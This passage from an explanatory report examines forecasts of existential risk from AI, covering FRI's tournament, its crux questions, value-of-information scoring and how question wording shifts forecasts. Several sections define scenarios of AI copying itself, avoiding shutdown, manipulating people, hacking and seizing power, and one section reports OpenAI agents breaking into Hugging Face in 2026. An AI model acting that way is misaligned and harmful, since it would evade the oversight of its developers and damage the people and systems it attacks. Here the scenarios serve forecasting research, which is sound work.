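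| MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, but the experts gave the actual results about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The superforecasters were closer on two measures of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both areas the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate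 technology. The experts in the two areas were mostly different people, so the pattern may not reflect a single shared bias.

Individual forecasters didn't beat either of the simple rules, which were to assume no change or to assume that trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the first rule but not the second. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The rules would do well on such questions in almost any period without a catastrophe, including the years just before one, so their success is no evidence that the risk is low.

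The institute also divided participants into four groups by short-range accuracy and compared their forecasts of risk by 2100. The most accurate participants were not noticeably more or less worried than the rest. Accuracy had almost no correlation with forecasts of any of the long-run risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

This weakens the case that good reciprocal scores indicate accuracy about AI risk. If they did, and if the same skill applied to both short-range and long-range forecasts, the people with the best short-range records should also have given lower estimates. But there were only 38 questions, several of them closely related, and according to Telling the Future it takes a hundred or so to distinguish skill from luck. With such a noisy measure of skill, a real correlation could easily look like zero. Very few of the questions were about AI, so a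 participant could also have ranked among the most accurate while badly underestimating AI progress.

When the next group of questions resolves in 2030, the institute will be able to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views on existential risk.

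## Using near-term events as substitutes for distant risk

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but forecasters can say now how a nearer event would change their beliefs. If one test result in 2030 would make a forecaster much more worried about AI and the opposite result would reassure her, the test is a crux and can stand in for part of the distant question. FRI looked for cruxes in its 2023 adversarial collaboration and in a series of interviews it called conditional trees.

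Ana's forecasts have to fit together. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a forecaster like Ana gives an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 a 20% chance. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if that happens, her forecast of a catastrophe will rise to 28%. Her forecast if it doesn't happen, r, follows from these numbers, because her two possible future forecasts must average out to her present one:

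35% × 28% + 65% × r = 20%

This gives r = 15.7%. If Ana expected to be more worried whichever way the question resolved, she should be more worried already. In the collaboration, FRI asked participants only for their forecasts if each event happened, and used this rule to calculate their forecasts if it didn't.

The rule also limits how far a sceptic can expect their forecast to rise. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later raise that forecast to 1%. A sceptic must therefore think that any event that would greatly raise their forecast is unlikely.

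### Value of information

A crux is useful if it has a reasonable chance of happening and would change the forecast a lot. FRI combines the two in a measure called the value of information. It first measures the size of each change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions. For a forecast that moves from p to q, this is:

D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

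It then weights the two possible changes by their probabilities. If U is the catastrophe and c is the near-term event:

Value of information = P(c) × D(P(U if c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U if not c), P(U))

With base-10 logarithms, Ana's move from 20% to 28% has a size of 0.00797 and her move to 15.7% has a size of 0.00267. The value of information is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045.

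That number is hard to interpret by itself, so FRI divides it by the value of the best possible question, whose answer would make Ana certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, that maximum is 0.217. Her crux has about 2.1% of the maximum value, so she should expect the answer to remove about that share of her uncertainty, which was a good score by the standards of FRI's project.

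The logarithms give weight to proportional changes in small probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted this because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often mattered more than one from 15% to 18%. But a question about a dramatic event still scores badly if forecasters think the event is very unlikely. One question was about AI disasters with rising death tolls. The sceptics' median forecast of a catastrophe was 1.3% if these disasters happened and 0.1% if they didn't, but they gave the disasters only a 0.25% chance, so the question had 0.01% of the maximum value.

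FRI also measured whether learning the answer to a question would bring two people's forecasts closer together. Suppose Ben gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and Cleo gives it 40%. Both think a catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely otherwise, but Ben gives such growth a 1% chance and Cleo gives it 44%. By 2030 they will nearly agree, whether or not the growth happens. If the real disagreement about AI risk were like this, most of it would be settled within a few years.

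### The best cruxes by 2030

Participants and FRI staff proposed about 250 cruxes. FRI turned 33 of the most promising into questions that took about ten minutes each to forecast, and four into fuller questions that took about an hour each.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI could replicate autonomously, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. FRI paired each sceptic with each concerned participant and calculated how much the answer would reduce their disagreement. For the median pair, the gap would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

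The groups' medians suggest even less convergence. If METR found these abilities, the median forecasts of a catastrophe would be 25% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics, a gap of 24 points. If it didn't, they would be 22.8% and 0.1%, a gap of 22.7 points. A positive finding would reduce the ratio between the medians from 167 at the end of the project to 25, but the sceptics gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

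The table shows some of the highest-scoring cruxes. "Value" is the median share of the maximum value of information.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: value | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% | 2.43% | 3% | 0% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 2.04% | 2% | 0% |
| Evidence of misalignment appears | 40% | 1.74% | 1% | 0.05% |
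| Researchers find a solution to alignment | 5% | 1.51% | 5% | 0.01% |
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 1.35% | 1% | 0.90% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% | 0.43% | 5% | 1.15% |
| Lethal technologies advance | 40% | 0% | 20% | 0.45% |

The groups' best cruxes differed because they were unsure about different things. Much of the concerned group's uncertainty was about whether anyone would learn to align powerful AI, or make its objectives match what people intend. Their median forecast would be 2% if there were a solution by 2030 and about 24% if there were not. The sceptics' forecast would be 0.1% in either case.

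Many sceptics doubted that AI could kill everyone, so the available means mattered more to their forecasts. Their median forecast was 0.75% if technologies capable of causing extinction advanced and 0.19% if they didn't. The concerned group's median was 25% in both cases, presumably because its members expected a superintelligent system to find some way of killing people either way.

METR's crux mattered to both groups. The sceptics had found theoretical arguments about dangerous AI unconvincing and wanted to see the abilities demonstrated. The concerned group would be reassured if AI progressed for several more years without these abilities appearing. But the crux is about AI systems' abilities, while Carlsmith's fourth premise is about how they will behave. A system could copy itself when testers ask it to but never try to in ordinary use.

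Each group would also learn a lot if people it trusted changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because participants would assume that their peers had learned something new, rather than because they would follow them. A survey could easily settle such a crux, but it doesn't help anyone work out what to watch for, because it doesn't specify what evidence would change the peers' minds.

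Even each person's best crux left most of their uncertainty unresolved. The median best score was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. These figures are probably too high, because the top score from dozens of mostly quick forecasts is likely to be partly due to chance.

### Why growth and new abilities told people little

For six questions, the median value was zero in both groups, so at least half of each group wouldn't have changed their forecasts. One was whether US economic growth would average more than 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Another was whether AI would write at least five academic review articles for reasonably prominent journals and at least five apps that reached the top ten in Apple's app store. The six also included questions about compulsory testing of AI models and about AI risk becoming a partisan issue.

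The likely reason is that the two groups already agreed about much of this. Both expected AI to outperform people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Progress by 2030 would be evidence about how soon that happens, but the groups mainly disagreed about what would happen afterwards. On a question about AI's coding ability, the concerned group gave a 65% chance of success and the sceptics 70%, so a success couldn't change either group's view very much.

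The concerned group's most informative question, at 8.9% of the maximum, was whether annual growth would exceed 15% by 2070. The group's median forecast of a catastrophe was higher with such growth than without it, but one participant would have become less worried, reasoning that if humanity survived a year of such growth, AGI would have arrived without killing everyone.

Cruxes can mislead even if participants answer them carefully. A new safety law might reduce the risk from AI, but it might also be a sign that something had frightened politicians into passing it, so a forecaster could become more worried on hearing of the law without thinking that it does harm. Participants may also imagine different events when they read the same question. If asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried participant may picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic pictures a trivial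 case that only just meets the criteria. If the trivial case happened, the worried participant might not raise their forecast as planned.

### From interviews to conditional trees

In the conditional trees project, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, FRI got its ideas from the 24 interviews mentioned earlier, 21 of them with experts on AI or existential risk. Each interview took about an hour:

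1. The interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.
2. They suggested events by an early date, often 2030, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot.
3. They chose the best event, or a combination, and gave a new probability of extinction if it happened.
4. They repeated this for later dates, typically 2050 and 2070.

Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of their ideas led to a particularly valuable question. A separate team then wrote the resolution criteria, looking for events that would wrongly count as "yes" or "no". The team also changed thresholds and dropped conditions to avoid questions whose answers were almost certain. These changes could make a question more informative but also move it further from what the expert had in mind.

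The interviews produced 75 questions, some of which the team never finished. Eight superforecasters sceptical about AI risk, who had all taken part in the adversarial collaboration, narrowed the list with one-minute forecasts, then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven concerned experts each answered a random selection. In the next table, "value" is the mean share of the maximum, so the scores aren't comparable with the medians above.

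| Question | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: value | Experts: chance | Experts: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over 1 million people and the response is insufficient | 6% | 6.34% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 16% | 3.55% | 37% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years to 2030 | 33% | 1.68% | 17% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 38% | 1.59% | 54% | 3.00% |
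| Extinction-level pathogens look feasible by 2030 | 39% | 1.37% | 25% | 0.18% |
| High AI spending, difficult alignment and little political attention by 2070 | 38% | 0.54% | 19% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI by 2070 | 34% | 0.37% | 46% | 14.71% |

The experts' favourite question was whether there would be no aligned AGI by 2070. On average, a "yes" would multiply the experts' extinction forecasts by 1.5 and the superforecasters' by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there was no AGI at all.

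Among questions resolving around 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. The platforms hadn't chosen their questions to help predict extinction risk, so the comparison mostly shows that popular questions are poor warning signs of extinction. One was whether an AI would pass the Turing test in a well-known bet before 2030. The superforecasters gave this a 43% chance but would hardly have changed their extinction forecasts if it happened.

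The ranking of individual questions is much less reliable. Most of the score for administrative disempowerment came from one superforecaster, who gave it a 0.5% chance but would have raised their extinction forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so half of this person's 0.1% extinction risk involved that event. Their score for the question was 25% of the maximum. Without them, the mean score would have been about 0.5% instead of 3.55%.

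The superforecasters' one-minute and 20-minute forecasts also produced scores for the 2030 questions that were almost uncorrelated (0.03). The question on deep learning revenue had a value of zero based on everyone's answers in the first round, yet it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the main survey. Scores for the later questions were much more stable, though mostly because one person's extreme answer hardly changed.

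Forecasters could learn more from several cruxes together than from any one of them. Seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of answers to four questions about administrative disempowerment, pathogens, power-seeking and AI-caused deaths. Their average extinction forecast would rise to 10.7 times its current level if all four resolved yes, and fall to about 0.3 times that level if none did. But two of the seven had already roughly quadrupled their extinction forecasts between the main survey and this exercise in early 2024, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Those changes were larger than most of the individual cruxes would have produced, and they came years before any of the deadlines.

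### Administrative disempowerment

The expert who suggested this question imagined a warning in which AI locked many people out of control over an important part of their lives, for example by putting them on a blacklist. It would cause significant harm, and the response would be inadequate. FRI's version resolves yes if at least one of these things happens by 2030:

- In one country in one year, AI systems operating there keep at least 1% of the population from all or a "non-trivial fraction" of their financial assets, or keep domestic entities from assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP. Either restriction must last a year or more.
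- In a liberal democracy, AI systems are responsible for preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from participating in a national election.
- They restrict the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents, through travel bans or by revoking documents, for at least three months.
- They restrict more than 10% of a country's population from using the internet, or legal parts or functions of it, for at least three months.
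- They legally restrict more than 5% of a country's citizens from certain types or areas of housing or employment for at least a year.

A judge could check most of these numbers. But the criteria no longer mention significant harm or an inadequate response, and they don't require AI to act against anyone's wishes. If a government banned children from social media and websites used AI to estimate users' ages, the internet clause could resolve yes, because children make up more than 10% of the population in many countries. A judge would have to decide whether the AI systems or the lawmakers were "responsible".

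FRI's question is closest to Carlsmith's fifth premise, that power-seeking by AI will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. It replaces this outcome with a restriction that may affect only one country for three months and that people may have ordered. It also misses a gradual takeover in which AI systems make all the important decisions but leave people free to travel, vote and use their bank accounts.

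### An AI shut down for seeking power

Another expert's idea was a conflict over power-seeking behaviour that causes people to shut an AI system down. In FRI's version, developers must attempt "to disable or destroy" an AI system that they created and that cost at least $5 million to develop. They can do this voluntarily or because a regulator forces them to. The attempt must come by 2050, after the system has autonomously done at least one of the following:

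- requisitioned a large amount of computing power
- opened or taken control of a bank account or crypto wallet
- tried to manipulate people into acting for it
- infiltrated the controls of infrastructure or a factory
- acquired, seized control of or interfered with weapons
- taken steps to copy itself or to get around attempts to restrict it
- engaged in hacking or cyberattacks

This question is fairly close to Carlsmith's fourth premise, but it doesn't require the behaviour to be unintended or to cause any harm, let alone damage on the scale of his $1 trillion example. If a company let its AI agent open a bank account and later replaced the agent with a newer one, a judge reading the question literally could resolve it as yes. This is because the question only requires the shutdown to come "after" the behaviour, while the expert's prompt required the behaviour to cause the shutdown.

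The question could also miss the worst cases. It would resolve no if an AI system gained power without its developers noticing, or if they noticed but found it too profitable to switch off. A failed shutdown would still count, because the question only requires developers to attempt one.

### An insufficient policy response

The expert who suggested administrative disempowerment also suggested this question. In their scenario, powerful AI systems control much of the physical world, with lethal results, and governments respond inadequately to clear harm. FRI's question requires three things by 2050:

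1. AI systems cause more than 1 million deaths in one incident, or in related incidents within a year.
2. An expert panel finds that nobody in nominal control of the systems' decisions intended the deaths.
3. Within two years, an expert panel finds that the global response has reduced the probability of a similar incident in the next three years by less than 10%.

The "10%" in the last condition can be read in two ways. If it means a tenth of the original probability, a response that cuts the chance of another disaster from 5% to 4.4% is sufficient, although most people would probably consider it weak. If it means ten percentage points, no response to a 5% risk could be sufficient, because the risk can't fall by more than five points. Under either reading, the panel must estimate how likely a second disaster would have been without the response.

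The question tests part of the reasoning behind Carlsmith's fifth premise, which depends on people failing to correct a problem after it has done serious damage. But it doesn't require the AI to seek power, so a million deaths caused by an incompetent medical AI could count. Two years of weak policy also wouldn't establish permanent disempowerment, since governments could act in the third year.

Metaculus has a version of this question that assumes the deaths have happened. It appears among the questions related to lbiii's question on whether AI will reduce the population below 5,000. In October 2025, 34 forecasters gave an 80% chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than 1 million people before 2050. The superforecasters' 6% is for the deaths and an insufficient response together, so the two forecasts are compatible. If the superforecasters had also thought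 an insufficient response 80% likely after such deaths, their 6% would imply a 7.5% chance of the deaths.

### Two of the wordings in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and METR published a report on the intrusion in August. Hacking is on the list in the power-seeking question, so the behaviour would count if the agents acted autonomously. The agents probably meet the cost threshold, given that AlphaGo Zero, a game-playing program from 2017, cost an estimated $35 million to train.

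The question's resolution depends on the phrase "disable or destroy", and FRI doesn't specify whether the "AI system" is the underlying model or the particular agents running on it. Stopping the agents would be enough if they are the system, but if the model is, OpenAI would have to try to take it out of service, and a temporary pause might not count. The criterion could also become easier to meet over time, because retiring the model years later for being out of date would still come "after" the hacking.

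The intrusion does not meet the criteria for administrative disempowerment, because breaking into one company doesn't in itself keep 5% of voters from an election or 1% of a country's people from their savings for a year. A judge can decide this from the size and duration thresholds, without knowing the agents' motives. Agents could break into one company after another and the answer would still be no, unless they locked enough people out for long enough.

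The intrusion also doesn't settle the METR crux from the adversarial collaboration. Breaking into another company's systems requires some of the skills an AI would need to survive on its own, but it isn't proof that the AI could copy itself there, pay for computing power and avoid shutdown. An AI might show only one or two of these abilities in an evaluation, and a judge would then have to decide whether the crux required all of them.

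## Whether sharper definitions narrowed the spread of forecasts

Strict criteria let a judge resolve a question, and they might also reduce disagreement about AI risk if people disagree because they read the same words differently. One of Good Judgment's superforecasters answered everything twice because Carlsmith's term "strategic awareness" could mean two things. If many forecasters choose different meanings without saying so, defining the term more precisely should narrow the spread of their forecasts.

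A sharper definition could also widen the spread of forecasts. Suppose Ana and Ben both give "an AI catastrophe" a 10% chance, but Ana is thinking of human extinction and Ben of a stock market crash. If the question then defines a catastrophe as the death of 10% of humanity, Ana has no reason to lower her forecast, but Ben may drop his to 0.1%, revealing a hundredfold disagreement that the vague wording had hidden.

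A clean test would be to randomly assign half of a group a vague question and the other half a precise version, then compare the spread of answers in each half. None of the studies described here follows this design exactly, and they measure spread in different ways.

### How to measure spread

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of forecasts from their average. The interquartile range is the distance between the forecasts a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranking, so it ignores extreme answers. Researchers usually give both in percentage points, or in years if the question asks for a date. To compare two groups, they can divide one median by the other or take the difference in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are:

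ln(p / (1 − p))

These measures can move in opposite directions. In the next table, Ana and Ben answer a vague question and then a strict one about a rarer event. The standard deviation of two forecasts is half the difference between them.

| | Ana | Ben | Standard deviation | Ratio | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague question | 20% | 2% | 9 points | 10 | 2.5 |
| Strict question | 2% | 0.04% | 0.98 points | 50 | 3.9 |

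The strict question reduced disagreement by almost nine tenths as measured by standard deviation, but increased it by the other two measures. Strict questions about AI risk are often about rarer events, so their forecasts will usually be closer together in percentage points even if forecasters agree no more than before.

For small probabilities, the ratio between two forecasts and the difference in their log-odds give similar measures of spread. The two measures differ for large probabilities, such as forecasts on Carlsmith's first two premises. If Ana gives an event 99% and Ben gives it 50%, the ratio is about 2. If the question is instead whether the event will fail to happen, their forecasts become 1% and 50%, and the ratio is 50. The difference in log-odds is 4.6 for both questions.

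Another weakness of the standard deviation is that one person can determine most of it. For extinction from AI by 2030, the XPT's superforecasters had a median of 0.0001% and a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points, or 26,000 times the median. A reader of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* thought this had to be an error. One of the tournament's analysts confirmed the figure but called it "a little misleading" because the forecasts were far from normally distributed. The highest forecast in the first stage was 21.9%. In a group of 88, one such forecast and 87 zeros would give a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

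### Convergence during the XPT

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports how the standard deviation of forecasts changed during the tournament for two questions about the arrival of AI. One was when a single system would pass four tests, and the other was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed.

| Question | Group | Forecasters | Change in standard deviation |
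|---|---|---|---|
| Date of "advanced AI" | Superforecasters | 32–34 | −38% |
| Date of "advanced AI" | Domain experts | 9 | +35% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | Superforecasters | 27–32 | −42% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | Domain experts | 5 | +207% |

The superforecasters' forecasts converged, while the experts' spread further apart. But with only five experts, one person could have caused the 207% rise in standard deviation. If five experts start at 40%, 44%, 46%, 48% and 52%, and the last later moves to 75%, the median stays at 46% but the standard deviation rises by 212%. About half of the tournament's experts also dropped out during it, so some of the change may be due to who remained.

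The superforecasters' figures are more reliable, but they are weak evidence for sharper definitions. Participants worked with the same criteria from start to finish, so a change in wording can't explain why their forecasts converged. They had also spent months reading each other's arguments. Precise criteria may have made those arguments more productive, but then the question with four tests should have produced more convergence than the one that left the definition of AGI to Bostrom. The reductions were nearly the same, and slightly larger for Bostrom. (This comparison is rough, because one question measures spread in years and the other in percentage points.)

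The clearest evidence on extinction is that forecasts still varied widely under a precise definition, a population below 5,000. In the tournament's published data, the highest superforecaster forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. The AI experts' forecasts for 2100 were closer together, but their forecasts for 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude. The definition was the same for both dates, so it can't explain why the experts disagreed more about 2030.

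FRI's report on the tournament found very little convergence within teams, and few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants agreed more about near-term AI progress than about AI's risks. Both kinds of question had written criteria, so the difference probably comes from people's beliefs about the more distant future.

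### A sharper definition that moved the disagreement

FRI's survey after the tournament comes closer to a test of definitions, because FRI asked the same people about both AGI (replacing human labour, or a comparable transformation) and transformative AI (the 15% rise in world GDP). The definition of transformative AI is much sharper, since a judge only has to look up a number.

The survey asked how likely each was by 2070 and, if it happened, how likely human extinction would be by 2100. The table takes the medians for 78 superforecasters and 23 domain experts from two of Hadshar's posts.

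| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio | Gap in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% | 1.5 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 3.75% | 15% | 4 | 11.25 | 1.5 |
| Extinction, given AGI | 1% | 6% | 6 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Extinction, given transformative AI | 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 | 1.1 |

By all three measures, the sharper definition brought the groups closer on how dangerous the technology would be but pushed them further apart on whether it would arrive. If we multiply each group's two medians, the chance of AGI followed by extinction is 0.13% for superforecasters and 1.2% for experts, a ratio of about 9. With transformative AI, the products are 0.04% and 0.45%, a ratio of 12. The sharper definition therefore shifted much of the disagreement from the technology's danger to its arrival, and left the total disagreement about as large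 as before.

One plausible reason is that an expert may think AGI could kill everyone before it raises GDP by 15%. That expert would consider a world with that much growth safer than a world with AGI, because humanity has survived long enough to see the growth. A superforecaster who doubts that AI can transform the economy would instead lower the probability of arrival. However, products of medians are approximate, the expert sample is small, and the two definitions differ in the events they describe as well as in precision. Still, the result suggests that a narrower gap on one premise can mislead readers who don't check the premises before and after it.

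### Tasks and occupations

In October 2023, AI Impacts and its collaborators ran a much larger survey and assigned question wordings at random. They surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers to two questions about when machines will outperform people at everything.

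| | "High-level machine intelligence" | "Full automation of labor" |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Respondents | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

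Both definitions covered what was feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it, and excluded jobs where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The forecast date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks. It should have been no later, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, or one complex task, and machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is unlikely to be the result of one unusual sample.

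Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the question about occupations had first forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They had also tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which may well have led them to choose later dates. Either difference could account for some of the gap, so it can't be attributed to the words "task" and "occupation" alone.

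Another experiment in the survey kept the definition constant but varied how the question was asked. Half of the respondents received probabilities and estimated the number of years until machines had each chance of reaching a milestone. The other half received future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability that machines would reach it by then. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away.

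The researchers also answered one of three questions about extinction, again assigned at random. Two of them differed in the cause:

- future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"
- human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the same outcome

The second question covers a narrower cause. Extinction because humans can't control AI would count under both wordings, while extinction in a war fought with obedient AI systems would count only under the first. Answers to the second question should therefore be lower, but 51% of respondents answered at least 10%, compared with 47% for the first. With samples of 661 and 1,321, a difference that small could be due to chance.

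Grace and colleagues report medians of 5% or 10% for these questions, which makes the effect of wording look larger than it was because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 47% of a group answers 10% or more, the median is below 10%, and the next popular answer is 5%. If 51% does, the median is at least 10%. So a shift of four in every hundred people can double the median from 5% to 10%.

All the respondents had also estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, assuming that high-level machine intelligence would exist. The median estimate was 5%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. Answers were similar on the questions that explicitly named extinction or disempowerment, where between 41% and 51% gave at least 10%. Spelling out the vague phrase therefore made little difference to these respondents' typical forecast. Grace and colleagues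 suggest that most respondents already took "extremely bad" to mean extinction or permanent disempowerment.

### Percentages and odds

The way people give their answers can affect forecasts far more than the definition does. As part of the XPT, FRI asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, as a percentage. Their median was 5%. In a follow-up, members of the same sample saw the odds of ten events, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their own forecasts by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

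The outcome was extinction by 2100 in both versions, so different understandings of "catastrophe" or "AGI" can't explain these changes in the forecasts. But FRI both asked for odds instead of percentages and added examples of rare events. Odds may encourage smaller numbers, since people mostly use percentages for events that could easily go either way. The examples may also have drawn people towards odds in the millions. To separate the two effects, someone would have to show one group the same rare events as percentages and ask another group for odds after more ordinary examples.

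A weaker comparison shows something similar. According to *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, a report on Americans' views of a public warning about AI, an estimated 66% of US adults in an earlier survey called extinction from AI within ten years "not at all likely" on a verbal scale. When a later survey asked for the percentage chance of extinction by 2100, the median answer was 15%. Because the deadlines also differed, the format explains only part of the difference.

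Specialists may be less easily swayed than the public. They work with small probabilities more often, and many of the XPT's experts had formed a view before it began. Grace and colleagues also found that the AI researchers who had thought most about the risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, although one might expect experience with rare events to lower them.

Still, the XPT participants' answers depended partly on the format of the question. In the survey after the tournament, about 36% of experts gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, but about 61% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within the next 50 years, which meant by the end of 2072. Hadshar reports that the shares among superforecasters were 26% and 38%. The two extra years can't explain gaps that large, so some people must have agreed with the statement while giving it less than a 50%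 chance.

### Other explanations for the gap

If definitions explain only part of the spread, some of the rest may come from worldview, meaning general expectations about how technology and society behave. The XPT's teams disagreed about whether people would give AI control over critical systems. Hadshar records the argument that they wouldn't because it would look too risky, and the argument that they would because it would be so much more efficient. Both sides knew what a critical system was, but they had different expectations about what people do when safety costs money.

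Part of the disagreement was about speed. When the survey extended the deadline for extinction after AGI from 2100 to 2200, the medians rose to 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts, so the ratio between them fell from 6 to 2.3. The superforecasters apparently saw a greater risk if it had another century to develop. Better wording wouldn't remove that kind of disagreement, but it can help show what forecasters disagree about.

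Even forecasters with good records can give very different forecasts. A reader of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* pointed out that thirteen members of the forecasting team Samotsvety had given a 25% chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no catastrophe before APS systems existed. That is almost twelve times the XPT superforecasters' figure for the death of more than 10% of humanity. A takeover needn't kill anyone, so some of the gap comes from forecasting different outcomes. But an FRI contributor who replied thought the gap was large enough to suggest that the two groups would also disagree on an identical question.

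Selection may explain some of the gap between superforecasters and experts, because the experts were much more likely to have attended effective altruist meetups. The tournament's specialists in nuclear weapons and biological risks knew no more about AI than the superforecasters did, yet they put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, about five times the superforecasters' median. This gives the selection explanation some support, because if special knowledge of AI made people worried, these specialists' forecasts should have been closer to the superforecasters'.

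AI Impacts recruited its researchers through their publications, and only about 10% of them had thought extensively about the social effects of AI smarter than humans. Their median estimates for extinction or disempowerment were still 5% or 10%. Only 15% of the people contacted took part, but Grace and colleagues found no sign of response bias large enough to change the results much. High estimates therefore aren't confined to people who already worry about existential risk, although most of the extinction questions in this survey had no 2100 deadline, and respondents could count disempowerment. Selection also can't explain why forecasts vary so much within each group.

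The earlier estimates in the XPT's briefing material, most of them 5%, may also have influenced participants. Anchoring on these numbers would normally pull forecasts together, so it could widen the gap between the groups only if one group were more susceptible. That is possible, since the experts' median of 3% was fairly close to 5% and the superforecasters' median of 0.38% was not. Anchoring could also have held down the highest forecasts. One participant, who had put extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had treated the material's 10% estimate as the pessimistic extreme and hadn't wanted to go above it.

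Finally, some participants may not have thought hard enough to change their minds. One recalled that only about a third of their group had joined the discussion. Another had seen people give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and one person forecast that fewer than 100 more humans would ever be born. Careless answers like these can greatly increase the standard deviation, but a few of them hardly affect a median, so they better explain the spread within groups than the gap between groups.

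The adversarial collaboration partly tests this explanation, because its participants put in much more work and still ended with forecasts far apart. But FRI had picked them for their opposing views, so more effort might bring a less divided group closer together. Spending the effort on fewer questions might also help. One XPT superforecaster found that discussion had yielded most of its benefit within a couple of weeks, and complained that the organisers then kept spreading it over 59 questions. He would rather have argued about when AGI becomes dangerous and how suddenly it would go from matching people to far surpassing them.
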